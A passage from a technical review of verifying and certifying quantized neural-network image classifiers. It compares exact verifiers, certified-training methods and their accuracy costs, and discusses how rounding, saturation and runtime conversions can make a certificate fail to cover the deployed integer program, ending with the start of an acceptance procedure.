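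| Two hidden layers of 100 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 |
| Two hidden layers of 256 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 |
| Two hidden layers of 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 |
| One convolutional layer, 4 filters | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 |

Running the solver and the bound computation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%, and more time per image helped EQV only slightly.

In the first row, a small network with no reported robustness training was provably robust on 96% of the images at radius 4, about the same as QA-IBP's 95.6% on the full test set. The comparison is rough because the sample is small and PyTorch's input steps may not match grey levels exactly. But QVIP's results also suggest that a small network can be robust at this radius. For the 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons, the largest robust radius averaged 9 over the 68 of 100 images for which QVIP could compute it.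 On MNIST, then, the main benefit of QA-IBP may be quick proofs for a large network, at radius 4 as well as radius 1.

QVIP and EQV both use Gurobi, a commercial integer programming solver that computes in floating point and accepts tiny constraint violations. Its answer can therefore be slightly unreliable even when the encoding is exact, a problem that bit-vector solvers avoid. For safety-critical uses, it is worth rechecking the proof with exact arithmetic.

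Exact verification of many-bit networks still seems limited to what these tools can do. In 2026, Debbas and colleagues cited them as the recent exact methods and described them as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

### Is quantized verification harder in theory?

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that Henzinger's proof that verification is PSPACE-hard doesn't apply to the usual robustness question. The proof had seemed to explain why these tools are slow.

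A quantized network may have weights that are already low-bit numbers, or it may be a full-precision network with a separate instruction to use a certain number format. Either linear constraints or bit-vector formulas can specify the allowed inputs and the outputs to look for. Linear constraints can describe a box and the condition that one score exceeds another. Bit-vector formulas can refer to individual bits and describe much more complicated sets.

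| Network and arithmetic | Linear constraints | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | – |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, exponent width fixed | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

Deciding whether a quantized network has an adversarial example is in NP, because an adversarial example is a list of low-bit integers that can be checked by running the network once. This covers robustness on a box, since one can check each rival class separately with linear constraints. In this sense, verifying an 8-bit network is no harder than verifying an idealized one.

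The higher complexity appears when the format is a separate part of the problem. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters, but a single number in that format takes a million bits, so even writing down a counterexample could take exponential space. Henzinger's proof uses such numbers. The richer bit-vector formulas, to which Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE, explain only part of it. Their own table shows that the same formulas leave the problem NP-complete when the network is already quantized.

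Verifying a quantized network and verifying its floating-point original are both NP-complete problems, but this doesn't predict how long a solver takes on a real network. In the EQV experiments, solvers left a larger share of images undecided for the quantized networks than for the floating-point originals.

### Ising machines

An Ising machine is specialized hardware that searches for values of many two-valued variables, called spins, that minimize a function of pairs of spins. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translates verification into this form. Its main idea is to number the pieces of an activation function in binary, so that a neuron with 256 possible outputs needs 8 spins instead of 256. The Ising machine returns a candidate combination of pieces, and an ordinary computer checks whether any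 allowed input produces it. If none does, the computer adds a constraint that rules out that combination and others that fail for the same reason.

On an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, the encoding halved the number of spins without changing any verdict. This result is for piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU, which has only two pieces. The saving should be much larger for the staircase functions of an integer network.

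*Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses an Ising machine built from computer memory to search for adversarial examples for binarized networks. Even an imperfect solution can be useful, because running the network on the proposed input shows whether it is misclassified. However, failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. The reported gains over an ordinary processor, 178 times faster convergence and 1,538 times better power efficiency, are projections.

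### Choosing a verifier

Interval bounds and a gradient attack should come first for any network, because they take little compute and often determine whether the network is robust on an image. The table lists suggestions for the remaining images.

| Network | Next step |
|---|---|
| One-bit weights and activations | A SAT solver that handles counting constraints, such as EEV's |
| About five inputs, any size or activation function | Split the box, or run the network on every input in it |
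| 4 to 10 bits, ReLU, up to about 100 hidden neurons | Integer programming |
| 8 bits, ReLU, two layers of a few hundred neurons | EQV's combination of methods, at radii of about 4 |
| Deep convolutional networks | Count the image as uncertified, or retrain the network on its bounds |
| Sigmoid, tanh or another monotone function | QA-IBP's splitting, with little hope for large images |

SMT is worth the computation mainly when the property concerns individual bits or the proof must avoid a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic.

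The last row may be too pessimistic. Lechner and colleagues present their verifier as the first complete one for integer networks with activation functions that are not piecewise linear. But once a device rounds its activations to 8 bits, a sigmoid is also a step function with at most 256 levels. QVIP could represent it with its yes-or-no variables by moving the thresholds between outputs, although the published tool supports only the ReLU.

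Any verifier has to use the same rounding rule as the device. QA-IBP and Henzinger's formulas round down, while QVIP and EQV round to the nearest integer.

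## What accuracy, time and scale it costs

Certified training lowers a network's accuracy even in floating point, and conversion to integers lowers it again. QA-IBP and CACTUS reduce accuracy further and add computing time. Measuring these effects separately helps, because a better training loss won't recover accuracy lost to a poor number format.

### Certification in floating point

The best certified accuracies for ReLU networks now come from distillation, in which a network learns partly from an adversarially trained one, the teacher. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, minimises

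loss = (1 − α) × D + α × L_IBP,

where L_IBP is the IBP loss over the full box. D measures how far the network's class probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the unaltered one. The IBP term needs very little weight. In tests on TinyImageNet, α ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering it raised standard accuracy throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply.

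*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces a similar method, CC-Dist. CC-Dist compares the two networks' activations just before the last layer instead of their class probabilities, and includes IBP bounds in the comparison. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. ImageNet64 is ImageNet scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes.

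| Dataset and radius | Teacher, standard accuracy | AD-CERT | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 | – | 28.62 / 14.12 |

At 8/255, the AD-CERT network's standard accuracy is almost 20 points lower than its teacher's, but it has certificates that the teacher lacks. De Palma's verifier certified the CIFAR-10 teachers on 1.2% of 500 images at 2/255 and on none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, at a radius of one grey level, it certified the teacher on 17.4% and the CC-Dist network on 32.6%, so adversarial training alone can give some certificates at that radius.

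Certified accuracy has improved much more at radius 2/255 than at 8/255 since the first IBP networks. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain IBP has a certified accuracy of 55.99% at 2/255 and 35.28% at 8/255. AD-CERT adds 9 points at 2/255 and about half a point at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned several methods with the same budget, also found that performance at 8/255 has stalled.

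Kaulen and colleagues warn that published figures are generally too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When the team instead tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, every method did worse, though some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. Tuning matters more than the choice between the leading methods. On TinyImageNet, it improved both the standard and certified accuracy of MTL-IBP, which adds an adversarial loss and an IBP loss, by about 2%. AD-CERT and CC-Dist differ by only 0.6 points of certified accuracy.

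SortNet, a different architecture, does better at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%, but reaches only 56.94% at 2/255. Its design ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. If each input changes by at most ε, the gap between two class scores can shrink by at most 2ε, so a prediction with a larger margin is certified. Checking the margin takes one ordinary pass through the network. Such networks might suit integer hardware, since a rounding error in one layer can't grow in later ones, but rounding the weights could break the limit on output changes.

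*LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with a similar limit to a billion parameters, but for the L2 distance. At an L2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in its comparison is 49.0%, from an older network called AOL. That radius allows every pixel to change by just under two grey levels at once, and the ReLU networks above reach about 65% for changes of that size. It also allows much larger changes to single pixels, so neither figure shows that one approach is better overall.

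### Conversion to 8-bit integers

Xu and Singh trained CNN7 networks with SABR, QA-IBP and CACTUS and converted them to int8. The SABR network before conversion is a reasonable reference point because its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within 2.3 points of AD-CERT's. Each pair in the table gives standard and certified accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show how many points of certified accuracy each network loses relative to the unconverted SABR network.

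| Dataset and radius | SABR before conversion | QA-IBP, int8 | CACTUS, int8 | Loss, QA-IBP | Loss, CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 99.12 / 95.21 | 98.45 / 95.62 | 3.01 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 95.67 / 91.24 | 96.07 / 92.01 | 2.16 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 64.47 / 56.90 | 71.24 / 58.33 | 5.93 | 4.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 32.57 / 20.75 | 49.38 / 28.81 | 14.38 | 6.32 |

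On CIFAR-10, CACTUS also loses 8 points of standard accuracy relative to the SABR reference at radius 2/255 and 3 points at 8/255. The SABR reference is itself about 9 points below an adversarially trained network at 2/255 and 21 points below at 8/255. So for CACTUS, certified training and quantization reduce standard accuracy by similar amounts at 2/255, but at 8/255 certified training reduces it about seven times as much as quantization does.

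Xu and Singh average their results over three training runs but give no standard deviations for int8. For comparable pruned networks, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was around 1 point. CACTUS's leads over QA-IBP on MNIST and at 2/255 are at most 1.4 points, so they could be due to chance, but its 8-point lead at 8/255 is too large for that.

Integer arithmetic explains little of that lead, however. At 8/255, the QA-IBP network had a certified accuracy of only 22.53% before conversion, and conversion lowered it by 1.78 points. Plain IBP reaches 35.28% with the same architecture in floating point. Most of QA-IBP's loss therefore occurred in training, perhaps because bounds saturated, as they did in the original experiments, or because the settings were poor. At 2/255, by contrast, QA-IBP before conversion (58.26%) did slightly better than plain IBP. At 8/255, CACTUS lost 2.48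 points from training for weight changes and 3.84 from conversion.

The conversion may also have reduced accuracy more than necessary. At 2/255, QA-IBP's standard accuracy fell from 71.25% to 64.47%. A network trained in simulated 8-bit arithmetic should be most accurate in that arithmetic, so the conversion probably used a different format or rounding rule. This fits the unexplained fp16 losses described earlier.

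It is also unclear whether the certificates cover the integer network. Xu and Singh used αβ-CROWN, a verifier for floating-point networks, and don't explain how they represented the rounding of activations in it. If they modeled only the rounding of weights, the verifier certified a real-valued network with those rounded weights instead. The int8 columns would then show only how weight rounding affects certification.

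### Why QA-IBP improved in the reproduction

Despite its losses, the reproduced QA-IBP does far better on CIFAR-10 than the original. The original, by Lechner and colleagues, reached at most 34.1% certified accuracy at a radius of one grey level, with 39.6% standard accuracy. Xu and Singh report 56.90% certified accuracy for the reproduction at two grey levels, a harder test, with 64.47% standard accuracy.

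A better verifier can't be the main reason for the improvement, because verification doesn't affect standard accuracy, which rose by 25 points. The two verifiers also certified similar shares of the correctly classified images, 86% in the original and 88% in the reproduction.

The choice of radii probably matters more. Lechner and colleagues trained their networks for radius 4, so at radius 1 those networks had given up accuracy for robustness they didn't need. Xu and Singh presumably trained a separate network for each radius. At 8/255, their QA-IBP network has 32.57% standard and 20.75% certified accuracy, close to the 30.0% and 22.4% of the best-certified original at four grey levels. The reproduction is still ahead because it covers twice the radius, but its advantage is much smaller than at 2/255.

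The architectures also differ. CNN7 has five convolutional layers, a layer of 512 neurons and about 17 million weights in total, while the original CIFAR-10 network has roughly a million weights. Lechner and colleagues found that larger networks lost all their certificates, so size alone should have made CNN7's certified results worse. Something else in the reproduction must have prevented this.

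Batch normalization is the most likely candidate. CNN7 applies it after every layer except the last, while Lechner and colleagues list none. Normalization keeps activations on unaltered images at a similar scale in every layer, which leaves room for the bounds before they reach the cap. For floating-point networks, Kaulen and colleagues say that batch normalization, a special initialisation and regularisation together allow shorter training and better results. However, normalization doesn't make intervals narrower relative to the activations, so it can delay saturation but not rule it out.

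The number format probably changed as well. Each neuron in CNN7's layer of 512 has 32,768 inputs, and PyTorch's default initialisation gives it weights between about −0.0055 and 0.0055. Rounding to the nearest step in the original Q2.6 format would turn all of these weights into zero. Xu and Singh's appendix describes scales computed from the range of the weights, which would avoid the problem. If they also adapted the range of the activations, they partly adopted the remedy Lechner and colleagues proposed.

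The training settings are harder to reconcile. Xu and Singh say that they used the settings from the QA-IBP paper, but also that they trained all their networks for 100 passes over the data with a weight decay of 10⁻⁵. The original schedule of 5,000,000 steps amounts to 51,200 passes over CIFAR-10, and the original network produced no certificates with a weight decay of 10⁻⁵. If the reproduction used that value, strong weight decay isn't necessary for certificates, which again points to the architecture or the format as the explanation.

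Xu and Singh compared their own method with what they describe as a best-effort reproduction of QA-IBP. Such comparisons can unintentionally understate how well a competing method performs. Melis and colleagues reproduced CC-Dist with a shared training setup and got a certified accuracy of 59.80% at 2/255, compared with the 64.43% De Palma had reported. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. More tuning could also improve Xu and Singh's QA-IBP results, especially at 8/255, where plain IBP does so much better.

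Someone could find out which change mattered by training the original small network and CNN7 with the same code, each with and without batch normalization. Until then, the reproduction is good evidence that QA-IBP can work on CIFAR-10, but weak evidence about its limits.

### Training and verification time

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training on an A100 GPU took 296 minutes with SABR, 312 with QA-IBP (5% longer than SABR) and 365 with CACTUS (23% longer). CACTUS takes longer because it searches for a harmful weight change in every batch. When Xu and Singh used CACTUS to train for pruning instead of quantization, training took 416 minutes.

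QA-IBP is surprisingly slow to train, given that computing interval bounds is usually quick and that, unlike SABR, it runs no attack during training. Simulating the rounding may be slow, or the code may not have been optimized. The original schedule of 51,200 passes would be impractical for this network, since it would take 111 days at 3.1 minutes per pass.

The total training time also includes the search for good settings. Kaulen and colleagues used 300 runs per method and benchmark for this search, which would take about 1,500 hours if each run took as long as Xu and Singh's SABR run.

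Verification can take just as long. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify the best SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest. The team recommends training networks that can be verified quickly instead of allowing ever longer time limits.

QA-IBP already does this. In its most demanding reported case, Fashion-MNIST at radius 4, checking the undecided images one after another would take only about 10 hours, even if every image reached the 20-second limit.

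A deterministic certificate adds no time to predictions on the device. Developers who retrain often spend the most time on verification, because each new set of weights must be verified separately.

### Larger networks and images

Xu and Singh also tested CACTUS on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the int8 version had a standard accuracy of 62.34% and a certified accuracy of 44.78%, both about 3.6 points higher than with SABR. On TinyImageNet at 4/255, conversion to int8 lowered the certified accuracy of CACTUS from 18.23% to 17.34%. After conversion, CACTUS was only 0.89 points ahead of SABR.

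Complete verification was too slow for these networks, so Xu and Singh used α-CROWN, an incomplete verifier. This may partly explain why the larger network has lower certified accuracy than CNN7, which reached 58.33% in int8 at the same radius. Networks trained with SABR's small boxes depend on a strong verifier, because their training never requires the bounds over the full box to be tight.

There are also reasons to doubt the TinyImageNet figures. Before conversion, the SABR network has a standard accuracy of 32.45% and a certified accuracy of 18.67%. Xu and Singh list the same two values in their pruning table for a different network, trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 90% of its weights removed. In four of that table's six rows, CACTUS's lead in certified accuracy is exactly 2.78 points.

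The TinyImageNet result would be remarkable if correct. SABR, tested at a quarter of the radius and with complete verifiers, reached a certified accuracy of 20.96% in the comparison by Melis and colleagues and 26.46% in De Palma's experiments. A copying error could explain the repeated pair. Until Xu and Singh clarify this, the TinyImageNet results are weak evidence that CACTUS scales, and the earlier finding that SABR lost only 2.22 points on this dataset should be read with the same caution.

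The next table shows the largest images on which researchers have demonstrated each kind of guarantee, with one result for each.

| Guarantee | Dataset | Values per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, many-bit integers | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 88% of 100 MNIST images proved at radius 4, two layers of 512 neurons |
| Exact solver, one-bit network | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 22.55% certified at 8/255 |
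| QA-IBP, 8 bits | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 56.90% certified at 2/255, in the reproduction |
| CACTUS, int8 | TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 17.34% certified at 4/255, subject to the doubts above |
| CC-Dist, floating point | ImageNet64 | 12,288 | 14.12% certified at 1/255 |
| Smoothing, mixed bit widths | ImageNet | 150,528 | average L2 radius of 0.916 |

Without the doubtful row, CIFAR-10 is the largest task for deterministic certificates on quantized networks. *ARQ*, whose smoothing results are in the last row, reports the same limit in its survey of earlier methods. Floating-point networks go only a little further, to ImageNet64, where their certified accuracy is too low for most uses. Deterministic certification has difficulty with large images and many classes in any arithmetic, so quantization is not the main obstacle to scale.

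All of these are image classifiers. No one appears to have published a certified quantized network for object detection, segmentation (labeling every pixel), or driving. *ARQ* lists detection as future work, Xu and Singh name autonomous driving among their motivations, and Lechner and colleagues mention driving computers as hardware that runs integer networks.

Object detection and segmentation systems would be much harder to certify. A camera image of 1,280 × 720 pixels has 2.76 million values, 900 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. A detector also returns a varying number of objects with positions, so a certificate would first have to define how far a position may move before the answer counts as wrong. Segmentation would require more than 900,000 class decisions per image, one for each pixel, and a proof that covers most of them might still leave out the pixels that show a pedestrian.

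## Checking that the deployed program computes the certified function

A certificate applies to a function defined by equations, while a device runs compiled code on particular hardware. For floating-point networks, the function and the code can give different results, and common verifiers don't rule this out. Integer networks can avoid this mismatch because an integer sum has only one correct result. But the device has to round, scale and saturate exactly as the certified function does, and developers have to check this for each deployment.

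### Why floating-point certificates can fail in use

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so programs must round most results, and the outcome can depend on the order of operations. The number 2^24 + 1 needs 25 bits and rounds to 2^24. Computed from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore gives 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Software libraries use different orders for speed. According to *TAO* (2025), merged operations and scheduling changes can make results vary even on the same system.

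Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these small errors to attack verified networks. They adversarially trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until the network only just passed verification on it, which means that some allowed input nearly changes the predicted class. Rounding errors can change the class close to that input, so Jia and Rinard made tiny random changes to it until the running network gave a different class.

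They tested five PyTorch implementations of convolution on 32 images from each dataset. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified input inside a box that the verifier had certified as safe. Each implementation failed at least eight times. Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases.

Since Jia and Rinard moved these images to the edge of robustness, the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary images. CROWN, a looser and incomplete verifier, also gave some protection, since it certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. But an attacker who can also design the network can make its rounding errors as large as its scores, and Jia and Rinard built a network that fooled CROWN on all five implementations.

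Some verifiers round their bounds outwards so that they always contain the exact result over the real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that the running program may still produce a value outside those bounds. Their proof needs only a sum of constants. For example, 512 ones followed by 2^24 and −2^24 give 512 when added in that order, and the lower and upper interval bounds computed in the same order are both 512. If the program adds 2^24 first and −2^24 last, rounding removes each 1 in between, and the result is 0.

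They showed that such a failure exists for intervals whenever the program may add numbers in any order. Zonotopes and linear relaxations have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they reduce to intervals. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them does not reliably give the extreme result.

Szász and colleagues also hid such sums in an MNIST network as switches that change its answers. With PyTorch on a GPU, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the hardest of these switches and another that reacts to the number of bits. Nobody would build such a network by accident, so the main danger is a network from an untrusted supplier.

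Interval bounds are sound for a deterministic floating-point program if the verifier uses exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the program. These details are often hard to get. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify enough of them.

### Why integer sums avoid the problem

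Integer addition gives the same result in any order. Adding 512 ones, 2^24 and −2^24 in a 32-bit integer register always gives 512. The certificate therefore can't be affected by how many images are processed at once or how a processor divides up the sum. For this reason, Jia and Rinard suggest quantization as a possible solution, as do Szász and colleagues.

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) describes the existing remedies, including heavily quantized networks, as far too inefficient for practical use. This seems too harsh for 8-bit networks, because chips such as the MAX7800x run only networks of 8 bits or fewer. The drawback of 8-bit networks is their lower certified accuracy.

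The register also has to be wide enough, because if it saturates partway through a sum, the result again depends on the order of addition. With a limit of 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. A register that wraps around still gives the right answer in any order as long as the final sum fits. A 32-bit register can hold the sum of about 65,800 products of size 128 × 255, twice as many as the widest layer of CNN7 needs.

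Some processors, however, first add pairs of products in 16 bits, and Intel's guide to its oneDNN library shows how this sum can saturate. To multiply signed 8-bit numbers, oneDNN adds 128 to one of them and subtracts a correction at the end. In Intel's example, the inputs and the weights are both (127, 127, 0, 0), so the correct sum is 32,258. Adding 128 to the inputs makes the sum 2 × 255 × 127 = 64,770, which saturates at 32,767. Subtracting the correction of 32,512 then leaves 255.

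OpenVINO's *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround* recommends detecting this by comparing accuracy on processors with and without the problem and looking for a difference of more than 1%. A single wrong sum can invalidate a certificate, so this test is too coarse. Limiting weights to 7 bits avoids the problem, because two products then add up to at most 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640.

### When floating point imitates integers exactly

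Training and verification usually run on GPUs, using floating-point numbers to simulate integer arithmetic. Lechner and colleagues don't state which number type they used, but machine-learning libraries normally use 32-bit floating point, which can represent every integer up to 2^24 (16,777,216). A sum of integers is therefore exact in any order if no intermediate result can exceed that limit.

The largest product of an 8-bit weight and an unsigned 8-bit activation is 128 × 255 = 32,640 in absolute value. A sum of up to 514 such products stays below 2^24, the limit up to which 32-bit floating point represents every integer exactly. In the QA-IBP network for MNIST, only the first convolutional layer, with 25 inputs per neuron, and the output layer, with 128, are certain to stay within this limit. The second convolutional layer has 576 inputs per neuron. The fifth applies 3 × 3 filters to 384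 channels, which gives 3,456 inputs per neuron and a worst-case sum of almost 113 million, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart.

The interval rules compute the centre of each interval as half the sum of its bounds, so the centre can end in .5. Storing the half takes one more bit, which halves the limit, so exactness is guaranteed only up to 2^23, or for 257 inputs.

These limits assume that every weight and activation has its largest possible value. A better test uses the trained weights, because no partial sum can exceed 255 times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, plus the bias. Ignoring the bias, the interval computation is exact if the absolute weights add up to no more than 32,896. For a neuron with 3,456 inputs, this allows an average absolute weight of 9.5 integer steps, or about 0.15 in the Q2.6 format. Weights in such wide layers are usually smaller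 than that, so the QA-IBP simulation was probably exact.

Errors above the limit would also rarely matter, because with a scale of 1/64, every sum above 16,320 saturates at 255. An error can change the output only if large positive and negative parts nearly cancel. Running the final verification in 64-bit floating point is an easy way to rule out these errors, since that format represents every integer up to 2^53 exactly.

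This argument requires scales that are powers of two. The Q2.6 weight 74/64 is exactly representable in binary, but 74 × 0.01 is not. With a scale of 0.01, the simulation can therefore put a value on the wrong side of a rounding threshold even when the sums are small. The argument also doesn't cover Winograd convolution, because its intermediate steps produce fractions.

Jia and Rinard suggest a repair for such errors. Suppose all activations are multiples of s₀, all weights are multiples of s₁, and the computed sum is wrong by at most E. Then the true sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the true sum exactly. For sums of integers, rounding removes any error below 1/2.

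### Rounding and scaling in real runtimes

QA-IBP rounds down after scaling. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks, mainly rounds to the nearest value and rounds ties to the even neighbour. In the example from NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*, 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4, whereas rounding down would give 2 and 3.

If a runtime rounds to nearest and sends ties upwards, developers can reproduce rounding down by changing the biases. With a scale of 1/64, they convert each bias to the scale of the sum and subtract 32, which cancels the half step that the runtime's rounding adds. No such correction works when ties go to the even neighbour, because each even output then comes from 65 different sums and each odd output from 63, while rounding down maps 64 sums to every output. A simpler option is to put the runtime's rounding rule into the verifier and certify the network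 again.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* describes the format used by LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite. It sets the range of each integer but no rounding rule, and warns that hardware may deviate slightly and not be bit-exact. The lack of hard guarantees is a choice about the specification, although Google attributes it to the nature of machine learning. By contrast, TOSA, a set of network operations that compilers can target, requires integer results to match its definitions exactly.

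The TOSA example in LLVM's *restore unrealized casts when lowering rescale ops* represents the scale as an integer multiplier of 19,689 and a shift of 15 bits, which gives 19,689/32,768 ≈ 0.601. The rescale operation also has attributes for the rounding mode and whether each channel has its own scale. An auditor can copy all these values into a verifier.

The mode matters because Arm software that creates these operations has an option to round twice. For example, 2.4375 rounds to 2 in one step, but rounding it first to the nearest quarter gives 2.5, which may then round to 3. TOSA also has an inexact mode. *Relax INEXACT_ROUND conformance*, a change by Tayler Lessa, loosens the error bounds in that mode's conformance tests, so passing them doesn't establish bit-exactness.

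Converters can also change the certified integers. According to *Quantize ONNX Models*, ONNX Runtime computes each symmetric scale from the largest absolute value. If a layer's largest Q2.6 weight is 1.5, the step changes from 1/64 to about 0.0118, and a weight of 1/64 becomes about 0.0118. The exporter therefore has to keep the scales used in training.

A bug fix can also invalidate a certificate. ONNX Runtime's *Fix INT32 bias overflow in QOperator INT8 symmetric quantization* corrects an overflow in 32-bit biases that had reduced some models' accuracy by more than 51%. The fix adjusts the scale of the weights and quantizes them again, so a certificate for the earlier weights no longer applies.

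### Other mismatches and how to find them

| Mismatch | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding rule | 3.75 becomes 3 or 4 | Run the scaling step on sums on both sides of every rounding threshold |
| Per-channel scales | LiteRT allows one weight scale per output channel | Copy every scale from the compiled file into the verifier |
| Folded batch normalization | A weight of 48/64 becomes 43/64 | Compare the certified integers with those in the compiled file |
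| Layers left in floating point | The converter has no integer version of an operation | List the number type of every value in the compiled network |
| Fused operations | An average of two outputs is 49 instead of 48 | Compare the device with an integer reference after each step |
| Image preprocessing | Two libraries resize a photograph differently | Compare the pixel arrays that reach the network |

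Compilers usually fold the constants of batch normalization into the weights and biases to save computation. If a weight has already been quantized to 48/64 = 0.75 and the multiplier is 0.9, the folded weight is 0.675, or 43.2 steps of 1/64, and the compiler has to round it again. Folding should therefore come before the final quantization and certification. This order matters for CACTUS in particular because CNN7 uses batch normalization.

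Fusing two operations in integer arithmetic doesn't change the result if it only reorders additions, but it can also remove a rounding step. Suppose a layer produces 48.75 and 49.75 before rounding, and the next layer averages them. Rounding down first gives 48 and 49, and their average, 48.5, rounds down to 48. A fused operation might instead average the unrounded values to get 49.25, which rounds down to 49.

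The last layer should be checked separately because rounding its outputs can create a tie between classes. Many networks end with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and LiteRT rounds these to multiples of 1/256. If ten classes have nearly equal scores, each has a probability of about 0.1. If the two highest scores then differ by 1/32, their probabilities differ by only about 0.003 and can round to the same value. The device should therefore choose the class from the scores, before softmax.

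These certificates don't cover preprocessing, because they start from the pixels that enter the network. If the device's resized image differs from the reference image by at most one grey level per pixel, a certificate with a radius of 4 grey levels around the reference still covers further changes of up to 3. The same radius may not hold for changes to the original photograph. Bilinear resizing takes averages, so it can't enlarge the greatest change to a pixel, but bicubic resizing can because some of its weights are negative.

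### What each certificate covers

| Method | What the certificate covers | Arithmetic used to check it |
|---|---|---|
| QA-IBP | Rounded weights, biases and activations | Integer equations, probably simulated in floating point |
| CACTUS, int8 | Rounded weights; activations unclear | A floating-point verifier |
| Training by Dang and colleagues | Any rounding of weights, inputs and activations up to a set size | Interval bounds or an optimization solver |
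| Bit-vector formulas | Every integer operation in the formula | Exact logic |
| QVIP and EQV | Rounded weights and activations | Integer programming in a floating-point solver |
| EEV | One-bit weights and activations, rounded pixels | Exact counting |
| IntRS | A vote over noisy runs of an integer network | Integer arithmetic, with a statistical error |
| *ARQ* | A vote over noisy runs of a quantized network | Apparently simulated integers, with a statistical error |

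The table describes the verified network, which can differ from the compiled one. Among the methods that train many-bit networks for a deterministic certificate, QA-IBP comes closest to verifying the compiled network, because its equations include every rounding and saturation step.

CACTUS is the most doubtful case, because αβ-CROWN may have certified real-valued networks with rounded weights instead of integer networks. Xu and Singh define quantization to include activations, but their training algorithm sets the quantization levels from the distribution of the weights, and they never say that they rounded activations during verification. Even for the floating-point version of such a network, the certificate might not cover every deployment, since Szász and colleagues fooled verifiers including the closely related β-CROWN.

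The accuracy figures don't settle the question, because Xu and Singh may have rounded the activations when they measured standard accuracy but not when they ran the verifier. The standard and certified accuracy in each int8 result would then belong to two different networks.

Rounding activations can greatly affect a proof. In a CNN7 neuron with 1,152 inputs and weights of about 0.04 in absolute value, rounding each input by up to half a step can move the sum by up to 23 steps. The typical shift would be less than half a step, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

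The CACTUS int8 figures are therefore evidence that the training makes networks less sensitive to conversion, but they do not yet establish certified accuracy on an integer device. That would require checking the same networks again with a verifier that models the activation formats and the rounding rule. The share of certified images could fall considerably, because SABR-style training relies on tight bounds and the extra rounding loosens them.

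### An acceptance procedure

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, a paper from 2026, describes a useful starting point. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) runs the integer program and a floating-point reference on a fixed input and reports the largest difference. It also checks that a second run gives the same output, and records a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of that output. For whole models it reports agreement without a pass mark. A certificate needs a stricter test with an integer reference, in which a single different bit counts as a failure:

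1. Compile the network for the device. Record a hash of the file and the versions of the compiler, runtime and driver.
2. Read the weights, biases, scales, zero points and rounding modes from the compiled file, and build a reference program from them in 64-bit integer arithmetic.
3. Run the verifier on these same numbers and rules, and not on the training checkpoint.
4. Add up the absolute weights of each neuron to confirm that no sum can exceed the limits of the device's registers or of the verifier's number type.
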